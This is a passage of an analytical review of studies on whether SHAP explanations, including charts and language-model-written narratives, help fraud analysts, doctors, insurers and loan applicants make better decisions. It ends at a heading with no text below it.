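In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three professional fraud analysts do their real task, reviewing purchases from an online retailer whose fraud model, a random forest, was already in use. The sample contained only purchases the model was uncertain about, since those are the ones analysts see at work, but the researchers chose them so that about half were fraudulent.

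The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data and the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. They reviewed 200 purchases in each of the first two stages and 300 with each of three explainers: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a purchase through each decision tree and records how each split changes the output. Every explanation listed six features in the same format. The analysts could accept or decline a purchase, but could not pass it to a colleague.

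| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate purchases blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

Adding the score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Jesus and colleagues call the loss of accuracy significant because its p-value of 0.08 is below their threshold of 0.10. All three explainers recovered some of the lost accuracy, SHAP the most, but none of the gains over the score alone was significant. If the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for SHAP's gain would run from about zero to 18 points. The study was too small to distinguish a large benefit from none.

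The analysts also said that LIME helped them decide quickly less than the other explainers did. LIME named the same feature in 89.7% of its explanations and used only 34 of the model's 111 features, while SHAP used 89. Yet on purchases that all three analysts reviewed, they agreed with each other most often when they had LIME's explanations (84.6% of the time, compared with 64.1% for SHAP). Repetitive explanations may increase agreement without improving decisions.

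#### What the fraud rate did to the ranking

The analysts approved most purchases whatever information they were shown, so they missed most of the fraud, and their accuracy was lower in samples that contained more of it. The published rates imply that 46% of the purchases in the data arm were fraudulent, compared with 53% in the score arm. If both arms had contained the same share of fraud, the score would have lowered the analysts' accuracy by about 7 points instead of 11.

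The next table applies each arm's published error rates to a sample with 50% fraud and to one with 15%, roughly the share among the purchases these analysts review at work.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy at 50% fraud | Accuracy at 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 60.1% | 77.0% |
| Data and score | 52.7% | 72.1% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.5% | 79.5% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.5% | 80.5% |
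| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.4% | 78.1% |
| Nothing (approve every purchase) | 50.0% | 85.0% |

At 50% fraud, analysts are most accurate with the data alone, which was the study's main finding. At 15%, they are more accurate with any of the explainers than with the data alone, even though they make each kind of mistake at the same rate as before. Real analysts might change their behavior if they met less fraud, and most of these differences are small enough to be chance. The last row shows a bigger problem with accuracy as a measure. At the real fraud rate, someone who approved everything without looking would be more accurate than the analysts in every arm.

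### The same analysts under working conditions

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same retailer, model and analysts, but new purchases. They kept the natural fraud rate of about 15%, increased the sample to 500 purchases per arm, and let the analysts escalate doubtful cases to a senior colleague. They also added two placebo arms, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant details. They replaced accuracy with a measure of cost.

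#### Percent Dollar Regret

Percent Dollar Regret (PDR) is the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. As in the earlier example of two analysts, blocking a legitimate sale costs 0.8 times its value, missing a fraud costs 3 times its value, and the possible revenue is four times the value of all legitimate purchases. Suppose an analyst reviews ten purchases of $100, eight of them legitimate, and gets two wrong. The possible revenue is 8 × 100 × 4, or 3,200 dollars. Her accuracy is 80% whichever two she gets wrong, but the cost varies a great deal:

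| Mistakes | Loss in dollars | PDR |
|---|---|---|
| Two blocked sales | 80 + 80 = 160 | 5.0% |
| One blocked sale and one missed fraud | 80 + 300 = 380 | 11.9% |
| Two missed frauds | 300 + 300 = 600 | 18.8% |

Given these costs, an analyst who has to accept or decline should decline any purchase that she thinks has more than a 21% chance of being fraudulent, because at 21% the expected losses from declining and accepting are equal (0.79 × 0.8 ≈ 0.21 × 3). To maximize accuracy, she would decline only when the chance was above 50%.

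In the paper's formula, $\alpha$ is the cost of a missed fraud as a multiple of its value. The paper gives it as −3, which can't be right for the formula as printed, because the formula adds the cost of missed fraud and a negative value would turn each one into a gain. One blocked sale and one missed fraud would then give a regret of −6.9%, and an analyst could improve her result by approving more fraud. The minus sign makes sense when calculating revenue, where a missed fraud counts as −3 times its value, but subtracting that revenue to find the loss should make the sign positive.

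The published results evidently use +3. When analysts saw only the score, they blocked 12.0% of legitimate purchases and missed 50.7% of fraud. At a fraud rate of 15%, and with the same average value for fraudulent and legitimate purchases, +3 gives a PDR of 9.1% and −3 gives −4.3%. The published PDR is 8.9%.

#### What the explanations changed

| What analysts saw | PDR | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated | Average time |
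|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
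| Data, score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

This time the score raised accuracy by almost 6 points but hardly changed PDR. Analysts with the score blocked fewer legitimate purchases but caught about as much fraud as they did without it, and blocking a legitimate purchase costs less than missing fraud. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest PDR. Approving every purchase would still have been more accurate than the analysts in any arm, but its PDR would have been about 13%, assuming that fraudulent and legitimate purchases have the same average value. The benefit of having analysts therefore shows up in PDR but not in accuracy.

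No explainer significantly improved PDR, accuracy or any other measure of correct decisions over the score alone. For TreeSHAP, the difference in accuracy was −0.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to +4.5 if the decisions were independent, so a gain of 5 points or more is unlikely. The study is much less informative about how well analysts caught fraud, because each arm contained only about 75 fraudulent purchases. Analysts with TreeSHAP caught about eight fewer than analysts with the score alone, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

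The explanations slowed the analysts down significantly, from an average of 51.3 seconds per purchase with the score to 67.3 with TreeSHAP. These times include a ten-minute allowance for every escalation. Without it, the difference shrinks from 16 seconds to about 10, because the other 6 come from five extra escalations among 500 purchases. The allowance also accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that analysts saved with the score compared with the data alone, since they escalated less often.

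The placebo explanations led to much the same decisions as the real ones. Irrelevant details also slowed the analysts by about 11 seconds. This suggests that at least part of the delay comes from reading an extra panel, whatever it contains.

#### The order of the arms

All three analysts went through the arms in the same order: the data alone, the score, TreeSHAP, the other explainers, and finally the placebos. Because TreeSHAP was the first explanation they saw, some of its 16 seconds may be time spent getting used to a new display. By the time they reached the placebos, the analysts could have learned to ignore explanations that didn't help, as Amarasinghe and colleagues point out.

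Their approval rate also rose from 71.7% of purchases in the first arm to about 86% in each placebo arm, while the share of fraud they caught fell from 48.6% to 38.7% with random features and 29.9% with irrelevant details. They may have become tired or more lenient, and they got no corrective feedback. A regression controlling for analyst and purchase value confirmed that TreeSHAP slowed them by about 16 seconds. But it couldn't separate the effect of an arm from the effect of its position in the sequence, because each arm appeared in only one position.

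The order matters most for the comparison between real and placebo explanations, where practice could have hidden a benefit from real explanations, or fatigue could have hidden a harm. It matters less for the comparison between TreeSHAP and the score arm, which came just before TreeSHAP.

#### Why the two experiments disagreed

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute their "drastically different conclusion" to the more realistic design. The cost measure did remove most of the score's apparent benefit. The recalculation at 15% fraud shows that the mix of cases could also have changed the ranking in the earlier study.

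Neither change explains why the score had opposite effects. With the score, analysts in the earlier experiment caught less fraud and blocked more legitimate purchases. In the later one, they caught as much fraud as before and blocked fewer legitimate purchases. The option to escalate may have helped by letting them pass on the hardest cases, or they may have learned to use the score. The difference could also be due to chance, because the earlier study used so few purchases.

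The two experiments disagree about explanations less than they seem to. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the earlier gain in accuracy as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. The confidence intervals for SHAP's benefit overlap, so both experiments are compatible with a gain of a few points or with none, and the later one mainly narrowed the range.

#### What the analysts wanted

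In interviews afterward, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions. They also suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen, to direct them to the relevant information and save time. A list of features beside the existing data takes more time because it gives them more to read.

### Eight versions of SHAP

Each of those experiments tested one version of SHAP, so a different background distribution might have worked better. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions, along with a control with no explanation. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews. The cases came from five datasets: card payments from a real fraud system, and public data on German credit, home equity loans, income and health risks in pregnancy.

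Every participant worked under several conditions and used the same screen in each. The screen showed the model's score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest SHAP values, short statements such as "Age value of 70 is high", and the case data. After deciding whether a case was a risk, participants rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and the explanation as clear or confusing.

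The table shows each version's insertion score, a technical measure on which higher is better, and its effects on people as odds ratios. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Source of the substitute values | Insertion score | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
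| Zeros | 0.88 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Averages | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in a fixed range (uniform) | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Other rows (marginal) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each feature from a different row (joint-marginal) | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Similar rows (conditional) | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactuals for the case | 0.77 | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
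| Rows with particular model outputs (filtered conditional) | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version significantly improved accuracy or sped up the slowest reviews, but the accuracy estimates are imprecise. For the joint-marginal version, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If reviewers were right 75% of the time without an explanation, they could be right anywhere from 71% to 84% of the time with one. The study gives no reason to prefer one version for its effect on decisions, though it doesn't rule out that some version helps.

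Confidence rose clearly with the conditional, counterfactual and average-based versions, and it rose most with the first two. But the charts for those two were also the most often wrong about the top feature. To produce explanations quickly, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate each version's SHAP values. The network's top feature matched that of a more careful calculation in about 90% of cases for the zero baseline, but in only 63% for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual one.

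#### Technical scores and human ratings

Participants found the two versions with the best insertion scores, filtered conditional and zeros, the most confusing. The zero baseline also had the best deletion score. The clearest version, joint-marginal, tied for the lowest insertion score. It takes each missing value from a different row, so its cases are even less realistic than those of marginal SHAP.

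This pattern could be a coincidence because there were only eight versions, so Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested whether the technical properties of individual explanations predicted how people rated them. After controlling for case difficulty and reviewer experience, they found that none of the standard quality measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence in the way their use assumes.

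One of these results is ambiguous. The paper reports that sparsity was negatively associated with confidence, and concludes that concentrating an explanation on a few features does not make it easier to understand. But its sparsity measure is a ratio that gets smaller as an explanation gets sparser, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the ratio was reversed for this analysis. If it wasn't, the negative association would mean that sparser explanations made people more confident, as designers usually expect. The averages for the eight versions don't show which reading is correct. The least sparse version, conditional, raised confidence the most, but the uniform version was nearly as dense and hardly raised it at all.

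The screen may also have weakened any effect of sparsity. Participants saw only four bars, so they couldn't tell whether the remaining features had attributions near zero or slightly smaller than the fourth.

This is still the most direct evidence that technical scores and human responses diverge for SHAP, because the background changed while the model, screen and explanation format stayed the same. However, the evidence concerns people's opinions of the explanations. The analysis did not test whether technical scores predicted correct decisions, and accuracy did not differ clearly between the versions, so there was little difference to predict.

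### Does higher confidence show automation bias?

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see greater confidence without greater accuracy as a sign of automation bias. This pattern is a reason to look for the bias, but not enough to establish it. Automation bias means relying on the model more than its accuracy warrants, so establishing it requires evidence of what people did when the model was wrong.

Suppose reviewers see 100 cases that the model got wrong. If they follow the model in 40 of them without explanations and 55 with explanations, the explanations have increased their overreliance. If they follow it in 40 both times but feel more confident with explanations, their reliance hasn't changed. Overall accuracy could be the same in both situations, because reviewers who followed the model more often when it was wrong might also have followed it more often when it was right.

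The paper doesn't report how often people followed wrong predictions, but it does report that they were much less accurate when the model's score was further from the truth. That could be because they copied the model, or because the cases that fool a model are also hard for people. Confidence was lower on those cases, and lower still when the model was uncertain, so it was still somewhat related to accuracy. The researchers logged the model's prediction alongside each decision and released their data, so others should be able to calculate reliance directly.

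The results for the fraud analysts were also mixed. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that they said they were sure of their decisions 24% of the time with the score alone, and over 10 percentage points more often with the explainers.

Practice alone can't explain the rise in confidence, because confidence fell back to about the level of the score arm when the placebos appeared at the end. The analysts evidently noticed that the placebos were poor. They rated their information as worse than when they had only the transaction data, although they still had all of that data.

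But escalation rates did not differ significantly between the explainers and the score alone, although the researchers had expected more confident analysts to escalate fewer purchases. The rate was lowest, at 1.2%, when analysts saw random features, even though their confidence was low. A bank worried that explanations will stop its staff from asking for help should count how often they ask rather than rely on confidence ratings.

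### Three studies from one company

Staff at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software, worked with university researchers on three of the four studies. Six of the seven people who worked on the 2021 experiment were at the company. A company that sells such systems gains little by reporting that popular explanations don't help, so commercial bias is probably not the main concern.

The bigger limitation is that the experiments by Jesus and colleagues and Amarasinghe and colleagues used the same retailer, the same model and the same three analysts, so they are closer to one case studied twice than to two independent cases. If those analysts disliked feature lists, both experiments would reflect it.

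The case is also unusual in ways that could work against SHAP. The retailer's model scores purchases from 0 to 1,000, approves most of those below 500 and declines most of those above 617, so the analysts mostly see purchases with similar, uncertain scores. An explanation might help more where a model is confidently wrong, but the model usually approves or declines those purchases before an analyst sees them. The analysts also spend about a minute on each purchase and can already see its details. An explainer that doesn't help under that time pressure might still help someone with an hour to investigate.

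The other evidence only partly extends the finding. Weerts and colleagues worked at a university and a Dutch bank, Rabobank, and the students in their study also did no better with SHAP. Four of the five datasets used by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues were unrelated to Feedzai's customers, but most of the reviewers were not professionals. None of the four studies both tested professional reviewers at a second organization and varied the order of the arms.

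The slowdown may not be limited to one retailer's analysts. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move stolen money. Early versions showed analysts a SHAP chart of ten numbers beside each score, with labels such as "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum". The analysts said the charts took a long time to interpret and required knowing how the model's features were defined. This is user feedback without a comparison group, but it suggests that some of the delay came from the labels and format rather than from Shapley values themselves.

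## Case studies in other work, and rivals that put SHAP into words

The fraud experiments included a condition in which people saw only the model's score, so the effect of adding SHAP could be measured. Three case studies from surgery, car repairs and insurance had no such condition, so they can't show that SHAP improved decisions. Other researchers keep SHAP's numbers but replace or supplement the chart with text, usually written by a language model. Readers tend to like the result, but the text may include claims that don't come from SHAP's output.

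### Doctors, car repairs and insurance

*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) tested Prescience, a system that predicts dangerous drops in blood oxygen. Five anesthesiologists watched replays of past operations and estimated each patient's risk. For about half the replays, they also saw Prescience's estimate and a chart of the features that had raised or lowered it. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random case with a drop in oxygen gets a higher risk estimate than a random case without one.

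| Prediction | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery, for the whole operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| During surgery, for the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The doctors' estimates improved greatly, but, as Amarasinghe and colleagues objected, the doctors received the prediction and the chart together. A doctor who ignored the chart and copied the prediction would have scored 0.83 and 0.81, better than the doctors did with both. The study doesn't show whether the chart helped, because it doesn't show how doctors would have scored with the prediction alone. If that score would have been 0.80 before surgery, the chart made them worse, whereas at 0.70 it helped.

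The study also did not test whether the chart helps doctors choose a treatment, the task for which they might need it. Participants only estimated risks. In one example, the chart attributed a sudden rise in risk mainly to a fall in the amount of air per breath, which an anesthesiologist can often correct. Prescience also predicted a higher risk for patients on high levels of oxygen, but Lundberg and colleagues suggest that those patients may already have been at greater risk. A doctor who took that attribution as advice might reduce the oxygen of someone who needed it.

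In their review, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) found that SHAP has since become the dominant explainer for these models and that the field still has no standard framework for evaluating explanations.

#### Goodwill payments at BMW

*Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) studies goodwill requests, in which a car dealer asks the manufacturer to help pay for a repair the warranty doesn't cover. An assessor at BMW grants between 0% and 100% of the cost. A model trained on past decisions recommends a percentage, and KernelSHAP explains the recommendation.

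The researchers first ran technical tests. SHAP did well on a deletion test, which they took as evidence of faithfulness. To test stability, they made tiny changes to 100 requests, such as changing the car's mileage by 100. The two most important features changed in at most 4% of requests, but the top five changed in about half. They considered this stable enough. But the text that staff later preferred can list about eight of the model's 26 features in order of importance, so two nearly identical requests could come with noticeably different lists.

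In a survey, 23 assessors, managers and technical staff compared two texts and two charts based on the same SHAP values. About half preferred a text that contrasted the features supporting a higher payment with those supporting a lower one, even though it didn't show how much each feature mattered. The typical respondent agreed that the explanation had increased their trust, would lead them to follow the recommendation, and would help them work faster.

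The study did not measure any of this directly. It recorded no goodwill decisions, timed no work, and did not measure trust before staff saw the explanations. Its statistical test checked whether answers differed between groups of staff, so it can't show that trust rose. Haas and colleagues also warn that greater trust could lead to over-reliance.

Decision quality is hard to measure here because no percentage is objectively correct. In the planned workflow, assessors decide first and consult the explanation if the model disagrees. BMW could show explanations for a random half of these disagreements and compare how often assessors change their minds with and without them. Adding some requests with planted errors, such as a wrong mileage, would show whether assessors also accept recommendations they should reject.

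#### Actuaries and situation awareness

*Situation Awareness-Based Evaluation Framework for Quality of Machine Learning Explanations* (Wu, 2024) tested comprehension as well as opinions among 40 actuaries, who set insurance prices. The model predicted the number of claims on motor policies. Situation awareness has three levels: noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A true-or-false quiz covered the first two levels, and the actuaries also rated their own understanding from 0 to 10.

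All the actuaries saw two older kinds of chart first and SHAP charts afterward. A higher score after the SHAP charts could therefore come from SHAP, from practice, or from having more charts to consult. Showing SHAP first to half the actuaries would have helped separate these causes. The quiz also omitted projection, the level closest to setting next year's prices.

The actuaries could have read this model without SHAP, because it was a regression with one coefficient per feature. The coefficient for driving in town was 0.36 on a logarithmic scale, which means town drivers were expected to make 43% more claims than other drivers. The SHAP value for a town driver was only about 0.13, or 14% more claims than average, because SHAP compares the driver with an average that already includes many town drivers. An actuary who used the SHAP value to set the surcharge for town driving would charge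 too little.

### Stories in place of charts

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* introduced SHAPstories, which GPT-4 writes from a case's features, their SHAP values and the model's prediction. The researchers asked GPT-4 for a plausible, fluent story of up to eight sentences that explains why the model might have made the prediction and ends with a summary.

In one survey, 66 laypeople found the stories convincing 93% of the time. They did not see the SHAP values, so they could judge only whether a story sounded right. Among 36 data scientists who saw the values, the figure was 78%. Only 39% of the data scientists said the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, but 83% were likely to use them to explain predictions to a general audience. Five objected that the stories made assumptions that might not be correct.

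Another survey tested comprehension. It asked 68 people to imagine that they worked at a bank and to answer four questions about credit decisions, once with a story and once with a SHAP plot:

| Question | Correct with story | Correct with plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best explains the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would a change in two features affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
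| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| What would you decide? (counted as correct if it matched the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first result is the best evidence in these studies that text helps people find the main reasons for a prediction. But it probably overstates the benefit, because every story ended with a summary and the question asked people to choose a summary. The second question is more troubling because the correct answer should have been "cannot tell", as it was for similar questions about the refused applicant's chart. The stories may therefore have encouraged a mistake. The story and the plot for each question also concerned different applicants, who may not have been equally easy to judge.

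The last question measures agreement with the model, which the stories did not affect. Higher agreement would not have been clearly better, because the survey did not check the decisions against what borrowers later repaid. The researchers had also told GPT-4 whether the model's prediction was correct, which a bank can't know when it explains a refusal.

### Text for a particular reader

*ContextualSHAP* gives the language model more background, including plain names for the features, the purpose of the model, and the reader's expertise and language. In a small test, five laypeople and two doctors rated how well they understood a prediction of liver disease, on a scale from 1 to 5:

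| Readers | SHAP chart | Chart and generic text | Chart and contextual text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Doctors | 3.25 | 3.90 | 4.20 |

Laypeople gained most, although the contextual text only brought them to about where the doctors had started. The doctors saw little difference between the two texts and wanted short ones. The contextual text explained what each blood test measures, so laypeople may have rated it higher because it taught them about the liver, whether or not they understood the model any better. Comparing it with a text that gives the same medical facts but no SHAP values would test this. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), which compares charts alone with charts plus generated text, also measures perceived understanding, along with perceived trust.

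*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) presents XstrAI, a system that writes separate texts for patients, clinicians and data scientists from the same SHAP values. One language-model agent plans the text, another writes it, and a third checks it and can send it back for revision up to twice. In one case, the checker rejected a text that listed high blood pressure among the reasons for predicting a stroke, although its SHAP value had lowered the prediction.

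Fifteen people, five from each audience, rated the texts written for them. Average ratings for understanding ranged from 3.9 for data scientists to 4.7 for clinicians, while patients gave only 3.0 for trust. Nobody saw a SHAP chart or a competing text, so the ratings don't show that XstrAI was better than either. The researchers also had three other language models rank texts from 14 versions of XstrAI and its competitors. XstrAI came first for patients and clinicians, though the three judges agreed poorly about clinicians. For data scientists it came third, behind two language models given a single prompt naming the audience.

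### A conversation instead of a text

*Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that can answer follow-up questions, which a fixed text can't. It turns a user's question into a command, such as one to calculate SHAP values, search for a counterfactual or rerun the model with a changed input. If someone asks what would happen at a higher temperature, the system can run the model to find out. This avoids the unsupported guesses that people make from SHAP charts.

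The researchers compared the chatbot with a conventional dashboard that had SHAP charts and sliders for changing the inputs. Three energy specialists answered five questions about a building's predicted electricity use with each tool. They got 14 of 15 answers right with the dashboard (93%) and all 15 with the chatbot. All three used the dashboard first, so practice could explain the difference. All three preferred the chatbot, but most of the questions required looking up or calculating something, and none required deciding how to run the building.

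The chatbot can also make mistakes. With the best language model, it chose exactly the right commands for 93% to 94% of test questions. In the remaining cases, a user could get an accurate answer to a question she hadn't asked. The chatbot describes what it plans to do, which gives her a chance to notice the mistake.

### Claims that SHAP never computed

The published samples contain several kinds of error. In one SHAPstory, GPT-4 wrote that a loan applicant lived in his own house, although the data listed him as renting. In another, about a pupil who the model predicted would fail mathematics, GPT-4 wrote that poor health "could be affecting their ability to focus on academics." A SHAP value for health shows only how that entry moved the prediction, not whether health affected the pupil's concentration. In a sample from *ContextualSHAP*, the language model suggested alcohol as a possible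 reason for an abnormal blood test, although the dataset contained only test results and basic details such as age and sex.

Such additions may be true, and they make a text more satisfying because they connect the features to a familiar story. Readers may therefore rate a text more highly for going beyond SHAP. None of these studies tested this by varying the added causes, but some of their results suggest that people need little information from an explainer to find a text convincing. In the image survey in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, people compared their own account of a model's mistake with GPT-4's. They found GPT-4's at least as convincing 75% of the time when GPT-4 had a counterfactual explanation to work from, and 67% of the time when it had none.

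Lukassen and colleagues found that placebo text also raised confidence in energy forecasts, so the increase seemed to come from the presence of text rather than its content. In another of their experiments, the explanations appeared to make readers, again language models rather than people, worse at recognizing unreliable forecasts for inputs unlike the training data. The explanations gave plausible reasons for these forecasts.

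#### Checking a text against the attributions

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) lists user surveys, language-model judges and automatic checks as the three usual ways to evaluate generated explanations. Users and language models can give a high rating to an explanation that invents a cause. An automatic check can catch some errors by comparing the text with the SHAP values.

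Suppose a language model writes this for the refused loan applicant: "Your savings of $8,000 lowered your score more than your income did. Low savings suggest careless spending. With $4,000 more, you would have been approved." An evaluator can split it into separate claims:

| Claim | Where to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Her savings are $8,000 | The application | Correct |
| Savings lowered her score | The sign of the SHAP value | Correct |
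| They lowered it more than income did | The ranking of SHAP values | Correct |
| Low savings suggest careless spending | Nothing in the SHAP output | Unsupported |
| $4,000 more would have been enough | A new run of the model | Correct for the lenient model, false for the strict one |

Musicco and colleagues automated the first three checks. Value agreement measures whether a text gives the right feature values, sign agreement measures whether it gives the right directions, and rank agreement measures whether it preserves the order of importance. The example would pass all three even though its last two sentences make claims that the SHAP output doesn't support, so an evaluator also needs to count unsupported claims.

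The same checks reveal a conflict between quality and accuracy in the texts for patients. The table shows the three systems that the language-model judges ranked highest:

| System | Judges' rank | Sign agreement | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| XstrAI | 1 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Single prompt, Qwen | 2 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Single prompt, Gemma | 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The judges liked XstrAI best, but it matched the SHAP values least well. Part of the mismatch was deliberate, because XstrAI moves features that patients can change, such as weight, toward the top. This may be kind, but it can make a patient think her weight affected the prediction more than it did. The changed order doesn't explain the low sign agreement. Some texts may have been too vague for the check to identify a direction, which is a different fault from stating the wrong one.

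Automatic checks can also be wrong. Musicco and colleagues extracted claims both with fixed rules and with a language model. They also tested Explingo, which *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes as one language model that explains SHAP values in words and another that grades the explanations. Explingo's sign agreement was 0.08 with the fixed rules and 1.00 with the language model, which can recognize a direction that the text only implies. A person should read a sample of the texts to see which method is right.

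A study could test whether invented causes improve ratings by giving two groups texts of the same length. One text would include the sentence about careless spending, and the other would have a neutral sentence in its place. Both groups would rate their text and then say whether the explanation shows that the bank's model assessed the applicant's spending habits. If the first group gave higher ratings and more wrong answers, the invented cause would have improved the ratings while misleading readers.

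### Which outcomes bear on usefulness

The studies measured four kinds of outcome:

| Study | Preference or self-rating | Comprehension | Agreement with the model | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lundberg and colleagues | No | No | No | Accuracy of risk estimates |
| Haas and colleagues | Preferred format, trust | No | Stated willingness only | No |
| Wu | Self-rated understanding | True-or-false quiz | No | No |
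| *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* | Convincingness, ease of use | Three questions | One loan decision | No |
| *ContextualSHAP* | Self-rated understanding | No | No | No |
| Musicco and colleagues | Understanding, trust, effort | No | No | No |
| Krjutškov and colleagues | Ease of use, trust, future use | Five questions per tool | No | No |

Preferences matter for adoption, since staff may ignore an explanation they find tiresome. But neither preferences nor agreement with the model can show that decisions improved.

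Comprehension bears directly on usefulness when the reader's goal is to understand, as it may be for someone who wants to know why a bank refused her. People chose better summaries after reading SHAPstories, which is evidence in favor of text for that purpose, although the helpful wording of the question weakens it somewhat. The result is weaker evidence that text would help loan officers make better decisions.

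Only the anesthesiology study measured how accurately professionals judged real cases, and it tested the prediction and the chart as a package.

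## Testing explanations with the people a decision affects

Studies in which professionals review dozens of cases are weak evidence about how well a person affected by a decision would use an explanation. A loan officer who reads explanations all day can learn from experience which ones to trust. A refused applicant sees only the explanation for her own application, not the model or what happened to other applicants. She may also have only one chance to use it, for example by saving for a year and reapplying.

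The bank's interests may also conflict with hers. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, contrast this with cooperative situations, where everyone wants the explanation to be informative, as when a team debugs its own model. An applicant may want to show that a refusal was discriminatory, and a bank that expects this has a reason to give explanations that are hard to challenge. People usually come to trust a human expert over many exchanges, and the expert would lose that trust by giving a false explanation, whereas a bank sending a single refusal letter has much less to lose.

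### Three tasks and how to score them

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and alter future ones. Each of these tasks needs its own measure:

| Task | What the participant does | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the refusal | Says why the bank refused her and what remains unclear | Conclusions that match the answer key |
| Contest it | Decides whether to object, and on what ground | Planted errors found, and objections made without cause |
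| Change it | Chooses what to change before reapplying, or decides not to reapply | Chosen changes that reverse the refusal when the researcher runs the model on them |

For the first task, the researcher can use an answer key like the one for the SHAP chart. An open question such as "Why did the bank refuse you?" should come first, because multiple-choice answers may suggest reasons the participant hadn't thought of. An applicant may act on her understanding months later, so asking again after a few weeks is worthwhile.

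For the second task, the researcher can give the participant an invented applicant's bank statement and a refusal based on a file containing a mistake. For example, the statement might show savings of $8,000 while the file says $800. Some files should contain no mistake, because otherwise a participant who always objects would get a perfect score. The study also needs a group that sees only the details on file, because SHAP charts often print each feature's value beside its bar, and people may spot the wrong figure without using the attributions. If the plain list works as well as the chart, the bank should send applicants the list.

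Unfair rules are harder to detect than typing errors. In *Explaining Models* (2019), participants rated the fairness of individual predictions, some of which were affected by a bias in the model. Their ratings distinguished the affected cases from the others more clearly when the explanation covered the individual case than when it covered the whole model. That is encouraging, but participants may have given low ratings without being able to say what was wrong.

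For the third task, the lenient and strict models from the earlier example make a good pair of cases. They produce the same SHAP chart, but saving $4,000 more gets the loan only under the lenient one. Under the strict one, a participant who could change only her savings should borrow elsewhere. Including both cases prevents people from scoring well just by assuming that saving more will work. The researcher should also record how much more people do than they need to. Someone who saves $12,000 more under the lenient model gets the loan, but $8,000 of that was unnecessary.

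Researchers can simulate this task before recruiting anyone. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* assumes a rule for how a reader would act on an attribution, such as changing only the most important feature. It then calculates the resulting change and how difficult that change would be to make. The result may not hold if people don't follow the assumed rule, which is a reason to let real people choose.

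*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of recommendations for groups, measured understanding by asking people to predict the system's output, work out what would change it, and detect errors. People found working out a change the hardest, and it took them almost two minutes on average, compared with about 40 seconds for detecting an error. Scores on the three tasks may conflict, and a single average would hide these differences.

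### Legal experts in place of applicants

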